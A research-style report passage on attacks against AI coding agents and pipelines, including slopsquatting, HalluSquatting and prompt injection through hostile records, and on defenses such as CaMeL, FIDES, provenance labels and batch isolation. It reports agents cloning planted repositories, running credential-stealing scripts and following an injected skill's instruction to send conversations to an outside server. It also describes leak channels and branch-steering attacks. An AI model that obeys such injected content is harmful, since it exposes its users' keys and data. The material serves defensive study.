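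The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. In one dataset, a single domain had both a new owner and new pictures, but the owner was only showing advertisements.

The researchers propose publishing a *cryptographic hash* with each link. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different one. The downloading program computes the hash again and discards the file if the two don't match. Six of the datasets have since added hashes, and the researchers added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

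The hash check also discards many harmless files. Of 2.9 million pictures from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, 62 percent no longer matched their original hash, because websites routinely resize and recompress pictures.

A hash also cannot show whether the original file was trustworthy. If a page of fake documentation was already a scam when the crawler collected it, its hash will still match, so hashes do not help with the problem that Chen and colleagues studied.

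They also don't help if the collected copy contains something that people later removed. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots, and a false edit stays in any snapshot taken before editors undo it, even if they do so within the hour. Carlini and colleagues used past editing logs, without making any edits themselves, to estimate that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 percent of English articles this way.

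### Packages that did not exist

A model can also write a name that nobody owns yet. Researchers first studied this with software packages, ready-made code that programmers install by name. Anyone can upload a package to PyPI, the main registry for Python, or to npm, the one for JavaScript, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name, and the next person who follows the recommendation will install the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the name *slopsquatting* for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

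In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the best-known experiment on invented package names with newer models. The original, by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, covered 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open-source models. Churilov gave the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found rates between 3.6 and 5.0 percent. The one open-weight model in this group did no worse than the rest.

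All five models invented the same 104 names. Anyone who registered one could therefore reach users of four companies' models, although the registries' rules block some of the names.

Few people seem to be registering these names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Others may belong to researchers or defenders. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public during those six months, but the names on it were no more likely to be registered than the rest. The groups were small, so the comparison could only have detected a large effect.

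The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. This suggests, more strongly than the scam experiment did, that a takedown doesn't change what a model recommends. But again, the models may have invented these names rather than remembered them.

How often models invent package names depends heavily on the request. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a personal computer and found invented packages in 0 to 10 percent of routine tasks and in 40 to 73 percent of tasks meant to provoke them. Other invented names are open to the same attack. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes generated code that refers to web domains and GitHub accounts that do not exist.

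### The wrong owner for a popular project

A programmer who reads the generated code might notice a strange name, but an agent may download the file and act on it before anybody looks. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026), Spira, Cohen and colleagues call their version of the attack *HalluSquatting*. The attacker registers a name that agents tend to invent and puts instructions for the agent there. This allows indirect prompt injection, and the attacker doesn't have to send the victim anything.

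Suppose the retailer's developer tells a coding agent to clone (download a copy of) a popular project and gives only the project's name. A GitHub address also contains the name of the account that owns the project. If the agent doesn't look up the owner, the model has to generate the account name itself.

Spira and colleagues asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the download command, 100 times per project. The models gave the wrong owner 92.4 percent of the time for ten popular projects created in 2025, but 0.9 percent of the time for five well-known projects created between 2013 and 2018. This is probably because the new projects did not exist, or were barely known, when the companies collected their training data.

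Many of the wrong answers named a real account unrelated to the project. In 27 percent of answers about the new projects, the named account did not exist, so anyone could have registered it.

Most of the invented addresses were of little use to an attacker. The answers contained 1,616 different addresses, but only 18 were both available to register and given by at least two models. Some of those 18 appeared very frequently, because models often wrongly used the project's name as the owner's name. All six models made this error. For five of the ten projects, the address with the highest average frequency across the models contained this error, and the account was available to register.

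### What agents did with the planted copy

The team registered one such account on GitHub and tested six coding assistants 20 times each. The downloaded copy contained a setup script that secretly collected passwords and keys from the computer. According to the paper's ethics section, the public copy was a harmless duplicate of the real project, and the team added the hostile files on its own test machine, where the keys were fake.

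| Assistant | Downloaded the planted copy | Also ran the hostile script |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Windsurf | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Cline | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Some assistants read the project's instructions and ran the script immediately. Others did so only after the user asked an innocent question, such as how to run the project. None refused because of what the script contained. The attacker had a favorable target, since five of the six models named the same wrong owner for it in at least 76 percent of their answers. The rates would be lower for a project the models disagree on.

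Spira and colleagues also tested personal assistants that install skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. In 127 of 140 trials with 14 skills, the assistant looked for a name that nobody had registered. Sometimes it dropped a word such as "skill" from the name, and sometimes it used the skill's display title instead of its registered name. The team had picked skills whose names seemed likely to cause these errors, so the figure does not describe a typical skill. But one of the 14 was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, and assistants on four different models chose the same wrong name for it in 38 of 40 trials.

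Once the team had installed a hostile skill, every assistant followed an instruction to send its conversations to an outside server. In most setups, the skill also gave the attacker control of the computer in all ten trials. The exception was GPT-5.4 Codex, which read the skill's scripts first, and there the attack worked in only 4 of 10. The team installed this skill privately, so ClawHub's malware scanner never checked it. The team did not build the botnet in the paper's title, a network of hijacked computers, but an attacker might build one this way.

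The companies replied between February and May 2026, and most said the problem was someone else's responsibility. GitHub said that creating projects under available names is expected behavior and that the risk comes from agents. Anthropic's bug-bounty program excludes invented names and other companies' products. OpenAI, Cursor and xAI also called the report out of scope, though xAI's safety team later said it was processing such reports for evaluation. OpenClaw holds that an operator who installs a skill has chosen to trust it. The developers of NanoClaw, a related assistant, pointed out that the attack stayed inside its isolated container, as intended.

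Three respondents were more receptive. Google filed a bug with its product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings. ClawHub agreed that invented names are a supply-chain risk and was considering whether to reserve the ones models are most likely to invent.

Most of the refusals are reasonable within the terms of a bug-bounty program. GitHub cannot tell that a download began with a model's mistake, and a model company does not control what another company's agent does with an address. The agent's developer is in the best position to act because the agent makes the request.

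### Searching before fetching

Searching the web first is very effective at preventing addresses that name the wrong project owner. In Spira and colleagues' trials with Cursor CLI, the agent gave the right address in 93.4 percent of the cases where it searched first, and the wrong one in 99.1 percent of the cases where it didn't. The agent decided when to search, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the gap is so large that other explanations are unlikely.

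Letting the model decide whether to search is risky, because its choice depends on small differences in wording. For one project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when the user typed "clone" and the name, but searched in 80 percent of trials when the user asked it to print the command. Gemini 3 Flash did roughly the opposite. The team recommends building the search into the download tool, so that every download includes one. Even then, a search can lead to the wrong address. Gemini 3 Flash searched every time for one project whose name resembled another's, and still gave the wrong address in 55 percent of trials.

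Web search is less effective against scams. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and told it to check its addresses, the rate of malicious code fell from 50 to 29 percent. *ClaimMirage* (2026) notes that search tools built on language models can recommend malicious links and accept a site's false claim to be official. In a case like the wallet theft, where no official service exists, the scammer's page may be the best match for the search.

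### Verifying the owner

An agent can check the owner against evidence that is hard for an attacker to fake, such as a link from the project's official website or the age of the account. Kong and colleagues' tests with disguised links showed that the text of the address is not enough.

The age of a domain or account is easy to check automatically. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) proposes a system that lets website administrators set rules for the sites they link to, including a minimum time since a domain's registration. Most sites in its data linked to newly registered domains only occasionally, so administrators would seldom have to adjust the rule. A minimum age would catch an account or domain that an attacker registered last week but miss older scams. Chen and colleagues think many of the scams they found had been online for more than a year. The rule would also block a new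 but honest supplier until an employee approved it.

### Pinning content by its hash

Once a developer has reviewed a package, the retailer can record its exact version and hash and refuse anything else. This works better for software than for pictures, because a published version of a package is not supposed to change. If an attacker later takes over the account or the domain, an altered file will not match the recorded hash.

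Pinning protects only against changes made after the first choice, so a developer who pins an attacker's package will install the same malware every time. Each security update also needs a new review and a new hash. For a live service such as the courier's price lookup, only the address can be pinned, because the reply is supposed to change.

### Checking links in generated code

Chen and colleagues think every address in generated code must be checked against lists of known scams before the user receives the code. When they wrote the paper, they knew of no major model that did this. General safety filters are a poor substitute. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails caught at most 0.7 percent of any model's malicious programs, OpenAI's moderation service caught none, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 8.4 percent. The code looks ordinary except for one address, and nothing in the code shows who owns that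 address.

The experiment cannot show how well the proposed check would work. The team counted a program as malicious only if one of three detection services flagged an address in it, so a check that used the same services would score 100 percent by definition. Both the experiment and the check would miss scams unknown to all three services. The services' lists are incomplete, because one has added 62 sites that the team reported.

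Egress control would block even an unlisted scam site if it let the retailer's program contact only the courier's domain. The developer who writes the allowlist must get that domain from the courier, not the model.

A program can check whether a package name exists in the registry, but an invented name passes this check once an attacker registers it. Raj and Sahu therefore add a classifier that judges the name and its registry record. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to prevent invented names during generation, but if its list of real packages includes everything in the registry, a name registered by an attacker would get past it too.

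These checks can also reject correct code. About a fifth of the names counted as invented in Churilov's earlier results were misclassified, mostly because Python programs often refer to a package by a different name from the one in the registry.

### Registering likely names in advance

A registry or a project's owner can claim the names that models are most likely to invent before attackers register them. PyPI already prohibits some names. When Churilov sent PyPI a list of more than 100 names that all five models had invented, it replied that its rules did not block 41 of them.

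Advance registration works best when models make the same mistake. Spira and colleagues calculated that claiming the most common wrong address would intercept between 9 and 35 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the project, and claiming the top five would intercept between 24 and 84 percent. The rest are too scattered to be worth claiming. A platform would have to keep registering addresses because new projects become popular every day, but a project's owner can register the matching account name in a few minutes at launch.

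Spira and colleagues also suggest that GitHub could forbid two owners from using the same project name. That would stop the attack they tested but disrupt ordinary work, since programmers routinely keep their own copies of other people's projects under the original name.

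## Designs that stop one bad record from affecting the rest

Checks on links, package names and schemas will let some hostile records through. The retailer can still contain the damage if its developers assume that a model may obey any record it reads, and limit in advance what that record can affect. The main technique is *provenance tracking*, also called taint tracking, in which software labels each piece of data with its source and keeps the label attached so that later stages can restrict what the data may influence.

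### A planner that never reads the page

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents the main example, Google DeepMind's CaMeL. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern. Like Jacob and colleagues' method, this pattern separates the model that acts from the model that reads untrusted data.

CaMeL has three parts, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*:

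- The planner, a language model, works from the user's request and never sees untrusted data. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
- The extractor, a second model, reads untrusted text and returns values such as a name or a link. It has no tools.
- The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Before a tool acts, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a function that examines the values and their labels and then allows or refuses the call.

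The planner finishes the program before any model reads the page, so hidden text cannot add a step, but it can still change a value the extractor returns. The labels and policies are meant to handle such changes.

### One link through CaMeL

Suppose the buyer types in the lamp page's address and asks for the wattage in the data sheet linked from that page. The planner might write a five-step program.

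| Step | Result | Source label | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the lamp page | Page text | Supplier's page | Anyone |
| 2. Ask the extractor for the data sheet's link | A link | Supplier's page | Anyone |
| 3. Fetch the link | Data sheet | Supplier's page and linked site | Anyone |
| 4. Ask the extractor for the wattage | A number | Supplier's page and linked site | Anyone |
| 5. Save the number in the lamp's record | Updated record | Supplier's page and linked site | Employees |

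Tools act in steps 1, 3 and 5, so the interpreter checks a policy before each of those steps. For step 3, the retailer could require that a link taken from a web page point to the domain the buyer typed and be built only from data that outsiders are allowed to read.

If hidden text on the page contains an instruction to email the retailer's price list, no email is sent, because the extractor has no email tool and the program has no step that sends email. If the extractor returns a link to another site, the policy blocks it.

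Suppose the buyer also wants a comparison with another supplier's confidential quote, and the program gives the extractor both texts in step 2. Hidden text causes the extractor to add the quote to the link. Because the link depends on both texts, its label allows only employees to read it, and the interpreter blocks it from being sent to the supplier's server. The interpreter checks the label and doesn't search the link for the quote, so encoding the quote doesn't help an attacker. But the interpreter would also block a link without the quote from that step, because it would have the same label. A better program would give the extractor only the page.

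### Task success, attacks and cost

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel software and 35 attacker goals. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks in its developers' evaluation.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with newer models and compared it with their own agent, Randori. Randori also tracks labels but lets the planner explicitly declare an untrusted value trustworthy. Some of the CaMeL runs under attack did not finish, and the table leaves those out.

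| System | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 67–71% | 5 of 622 runs |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 588 runs |
| Randori, policies always on | 65–75% | 2 of 1,296 runs |

Separating the two models stopped the attack in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, because the attack needed a tool call or file that the user's task would not normally involve. The policies stopped the remaining attacks but roughly halved the number of completed tasks, since many banking tasks involve reading a file and then acting on it.

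Both attacks on Randori exploited a task of this kind. The user asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file. With its policies off, CaMeL also failed in an unexpected way when the user asked it to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that could call any tool, which still let the file's author choose the steps.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) also compared CaMeL with no defense, testing five models on industrial tasks that required several agents. With its policies off, CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

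CaMeL also uses more compute. For the median AgentDojo task on GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defense. The extractor does simpler work than the planner, so using a model that needs less compute for it can offset some of the increase.

AgentDojo's attacks are now too easy to show much about security. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model with no defense resisted every original attack the researchers selected. New attacks succeeded 17.5 percent of the time without a defense and 2.5 percent with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5 percent of the tasks. In the same test, a filter let through 7.5 percent of attacks, and the system using it completed 90 percent of the tasks. The rates are all multiples of 2.5 percent, so there were probably 40 cases, and CaMeL's 2.5 percent would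 be one successful attack.

That filter might do worse against an attacker who adapts. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each attack based on whether it had worked. PIGuard, a classifier that had blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, let through 28 percent of the rewritten attacks. Some of the ten defenses tested still protected the agent, especially those that restrict its actions. Attacks worked best when the user had let the content determine what the agent should do, as in the banking task with the file.

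### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL trusts the user's request. If the buyer pastes a supplier's email into it, the planner reads the email as part of the instructions.

Garby and colleagues also found two ways secrets can leak despite the labels. In the first, a step that does not run reveals information. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a confidential quote is above $30. When the quote is lower, the change never runs, so the interpreter never marks the flag as confidential. If a later step sends a message when the flag is "yes", the message reveals that the quote was $30 or less. An outsider cannot write the program, so the planner would have to create this pattern itself.

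The second leak comes from retries. When a program fails, CaMeL has the planner try again, but the retry loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, so each attempt can reveal one bit of the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes that labels do not protect every program if they track only the data itself and not how it affects which steps run. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to fix this, but the study did not model it.

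Labels can also disappear between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its policies off. One agent read job applications from a database, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. A hostile database entry did not change the first two agents' programs, but the coordinator pasted a summary of the applications into its request to the third agent. The third agent's planner treated the request as its user's instructions and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

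The researchers fixed this by splitting each request in two. The instruction goes to the next planner, while values from tools travel separately, where that planner can't read them. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They then adapted AgentDojo for several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Protection | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
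| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate channels | 0% |

The separate channels lowered task success on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 percentage points. The retailer would need the same separation between the model that writes lamp descriptions and the one that reads them on Friday.

### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also uses a planner, an extractor and labels. Its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. Information-flow control means using labels to decide where data may go.

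Each value has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything that depends on an untrusted value becomes untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the value. When FIDES combines two values, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose the buyer and supplier A may read one quote, and the buyer and supplier B may read another. For a reply based on both, the list is

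{buyer, supplier A} ∩ {buyer, supplier B} = {buyer},

so the agent may not send it to either supplier without approval. This rule also catches an honest mistake by the model, with no attacker involved.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have the extractor answer a question about it. FIDES can also record the answer's type and rank types by how much information they can hold. A yes-or-no answer holds less than a choice from a list, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can therefore let the planner see whether an email requests a meeting while hiding the email's words.

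Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With policies, none succeeded against that agent or FIDES, after the researchers excluded cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged. A perfect score was likely because they had labeled every field used in an AgentDojo attack as untrusted. A real operator has to label the fields without knowing where an attack will come from.

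Across the four kinds of software, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84 percent of tasks without policies and 42 percent with them. FIDES completed 50 percent with policies. It did better with o1, a reasoning model that handled the variables more reliably. The tests did not use the restricted answer types, so they don't show how well that part of the design works.

Garby and colleagues criticize the restricted types because a reviewer cannot tell from a given run whether a small value was harmless or a real leak. FIDES also permits some leaks by design, since someone who sees which tools an agent calls may infer something about the data.

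Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on May 20 that developers can try an experimental version of FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. If a developer forgets to label a data source, the framework treats its contents as trusted and public, which is the riskier default. Microsoft has asked users whether to reverse this default.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes another experimental version, which runs in the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI and does not yet cover every tool. GitHub's server labels the contents of public repositories untrusted and those of private repositories trusted. These labels are a reasonable first guess, but an employee can paste an outsider's text into a private repository, where it would be labeled trusted.

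### One hostile record among 1,000

Suppose the retailer has 1,000 supplier records to process, and one contains hidden instructions. To save money, the pipeline puts 50 records into each call to the model. Because those records share a context, the hidden instructions can influence the results for all 50. *Efficient but Vulnerable* (2025) describes this attack, in which one malicious question in a batch changes the answers to the rest.

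If the pipeline makes a separate model call for each record, a hostile record can influence only its own result. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* calls this approach *map-reduce*, after an older method of processing large datasets. In the *map* step, an isolated model with no dangerous tools processes each record, and in the *reduce* step, a program combines the results.

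The difference is larger when there are several hostile records. Ten hostile records scattered at random would reach about 8 of the 20 batches on average and expose roughly 400 records. With separate calls, they could influence only ten results. An attacker who got one record into every batch could influence all 1,000 results.

Separate calls cost more because each one repeats the instructions. If the instructions take up 500 tokens and a record takes up 300, then the input is:

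- for batches of 50, 20 × 500 + 1,000 × 300 = 310,000 tokens
- for separate calls, 1,000 × 500 + 1,000 × 300 = 800,000 tokens

Separate calls therefore use about 2.6 times as much input. The calls can run at the same time, so the job doesn't have to take longer, and many providers charge less for repeated instructions. Tallam and Miller instead recommend combining records in one prompt to reduce CaMeL's costs, and give 100 receipts as an example. That would let one hostile receipt change the amounts on the other 99.

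The calls also have to keep each record out of the others' context. If one conversation handles the records in turn, the model still has the hostile record in its context when it reads the next one. Garby and colleagues' language has a command that copies the conversation, processes one item in the copy and then discards the copy. Their example uses it to extract postcodes from three addresses without letting one address affect another.

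### What the next stage may read

Separate calls protect the retailer only until another stage combines the results. If the Friday model reads all 1,000 descriptions in one context, instructions in a single description can influence the entire summary. Splitting the summary into parts doesn't prevent this if a final model reads all the parts as free text.

The retailer can prevent it with narrow fields like those Jacob and colleagues used, which hold too little for an instruction:

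- A category from a list of eight carries at most 3 bits.
- A whole-number price from 0 to 9,999 carries about 13 bits.
- A link identifier, chosen from 1,000 links, carries about 10 bits.

The model gives only a link's number, and ordinary code looks up the address in a table, as with the product numbers for pictures. The model can therefore choose link 17 but cannot add a confidential price to its address. The program still has to check where link 17 leads. If an attacker owns several links in the table, the model's choice among them can also reveal a little information, as it did with OpenAI's public pages.

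An attacker who controlled all 1,000 records could use their 3-bit categories to carry up to 3,000 bits, enough to spell out an instruction. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, should therefore do the counting and averaging.

Code can still produce a misleading result. Suppose 999 lamps cost $40 each and the hostile record gives a price of $1 million. The average price rises to about $1,040, while the median stays at $40. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* therefore recommends calculations that resist tampering with individual inputs. These calculations don't help if the nightly program looks for the lowest price, because it will select a single false price of $1.

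| Design | Calls to extract the data | What the hostile record can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 50 | 20 | 50 results |
| One call per record | 1,000 | Its own result |
| One call per record, then a model reads all the descriptions | 1,000 | Its own result and the whole summary |
| One call per record, then code combines fixed fields | 1,000 | Its own result and any totals that include it |

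In the pattern's original example, a system finds invoices and emails them to the accounting department. An isolated model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file labeled an invoice, but could do the same with a fake invoice. A second model then writes the email. The protection holds only if that model does not read the files, so ordinary code should attach them.

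### Retries, credentials and halts

A malformed record can stop a job without influencing any model. If the program keeps retrying that record, it may never reach the others. The retailer can instead allow a fixed number of attempts and then move the record to a separate queue for an employee to examine.

Three attempts are often enough. If temporary faults make 10 percent of attempts fail, independently of one another, about one in 1,000 good records (0.1³) will fail all three. The employee would find about one good record in the queue along with the malformed one. In a shared batch, however, a malformed record can make the other 49 records fail on every attempt.

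Limiting retries also reduces the leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's loop, since each attempt reveals at most about one bit. Every retry should start from the original record in a new context, because an error message may quote hostile text. The employee's screen should show the record as plain text and load nothing from it, or it could leak data as OpenAI's log viewer did.

Separate credentials for each stage are useful beyond the database. The program that fetches supplier pages needs internet access but no database password, and the extractor needs neither. Microsoft similarly advises developers to give agents their own identities for using tools.

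Pedro and colleagues' results with a read-only database account support limiting rights in this way, but they did not test a whole pipeline with separate credentials for each stage. Stages that share a machine also need separate user accounts, as vLLM's video decoder does, to protect each stage's keys from the others.

A pipeline can halt a stage when errors rise. Programmers call this a *circuit breaker*, and *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) includes it among its designs for agents, to avoid wasting tokens on a failing model service. If 1 percent of the retailer's records normally fail, a run of 1,000 will have about 10 failures and will almost never reach 30 by chance. The retailer could halt the stage at 30 failures and call an employee.

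An attacker could use this rule to stop everybody's updates by sending 30 malformed records. If errors were counted separately for each supplier, the attack would stop only the attacker's own records. The rule also misses a well-formed record with a false price, because such a record causes no error.

### Asking a person

Human approval can catch mistakes that labels and error counts miss, but people tire of it. If an employee spent 20 seconds on each of the 1,000 records, the job would take about five and a half hours, and the hostile one might get no more attention than the rest. Microsoft argues that frequent requests for approval scale poorly and make people less vigilant, though it gives no measurements. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* also warns that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

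FIDES requires approval only when an action would break a policy, such as by showing data to someone new. The approval request can list who would gain access and where any untrusted data came from, so the person reviewing it has specific facts to judge.

Tallam and Miller suggest matching the level of approval to the risk. Reading public data needs no approval, changing the user's own files needs a quick confirmation, and an irreversible action such as a payment needs stronger checks. The retailer could save ordinary price changes automatically and hold large changes and new orders for an employee to approve.

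### Tasks that depend on the data

These designs work poorly when untrusted data has to determine the next step. Costa and colleagues found this dependence in 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks but about 43 percent of its banking and messaging tasks.

Tasks on a computer screen are harder still, because the planner cannot predict what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write alternatives for every situation it could predict. The average program contained 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo, and about half of its steps were alternatives that a given run never used. The system kept at most 57 percent of the leading models' performance.

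The results with o1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 suggest that better planners reduce this loss. Many pipelines can avoid it entirely. The retailer's lamp pipeline, for example, performs the same steps on every page, so a developer can write the program once, without a planner. An assistant that answers arbitrary requests can't rely on one fixed program, but it could use fixed programs for routine jobs and ask for approval on the rest.

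### Writing the policies

Someone has to write a policy for every tool. Connecting a new server to Microsoft's prototype requires a description of each tool's output structure, a function that carries labels from the tool's input to its output, and a policy for the tool. Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules.

Standard policies reduce the work. Microsoft's prototype includes some, and MCP tools can also carry short descriptions of their effects. An agent could run a tool without approval if the tool only reads from a closed system, and ask for approval if the tool can destroy data. The tool's developer writes these descriptions, though, so the retailer should rely on them only for tools from developers it trusts.

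CaMeL also has the weakness that it checks tool calls one at a time, while the program is running. Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks the whole program before it starts, so it can enforce a rule such as "an employee must approve an order before the agent sends it". If a program breaks the rule, the planner receives an explanation and can repair the program before any tool runs. A model can translate such rules from ordinary English into logic, but a mistranslation would make the system enforce the wrong rule. The check may also reject some safe programs, because it simplifies how loops behave.

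### Harmful values of the permitted type

Like a schema check, a policy can accept a false value of the right type. Foerster and colleagues call one form of this *branch steering*. Their planner expected websites to show cookie notices and included a step to close them. An attacker put a fake notice in an advertisement. The model that read the screen returned the position of the fake button, and the agent clicked the button and went to the attacker's site. Every step was in the program, so isolating the planner did not prevent the attack.

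The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the position. They also designed attacks on both checks. An attacker can put the fake notice in the code too, or alter an image's pixels so that the first model's answer looks reasonable to the second.

The retailer has an easier problem, because it can compare a supplier's values with other sources, such as the manufacturer's data sheet. It can also limit the loss from a wrong value, for example by capping spending on automatic orders. After a wrong value is found, the source labels identify the other records from the same supplier. A false price within the normal range would still pass, and the retailer might discover it only when the invoice arrived.
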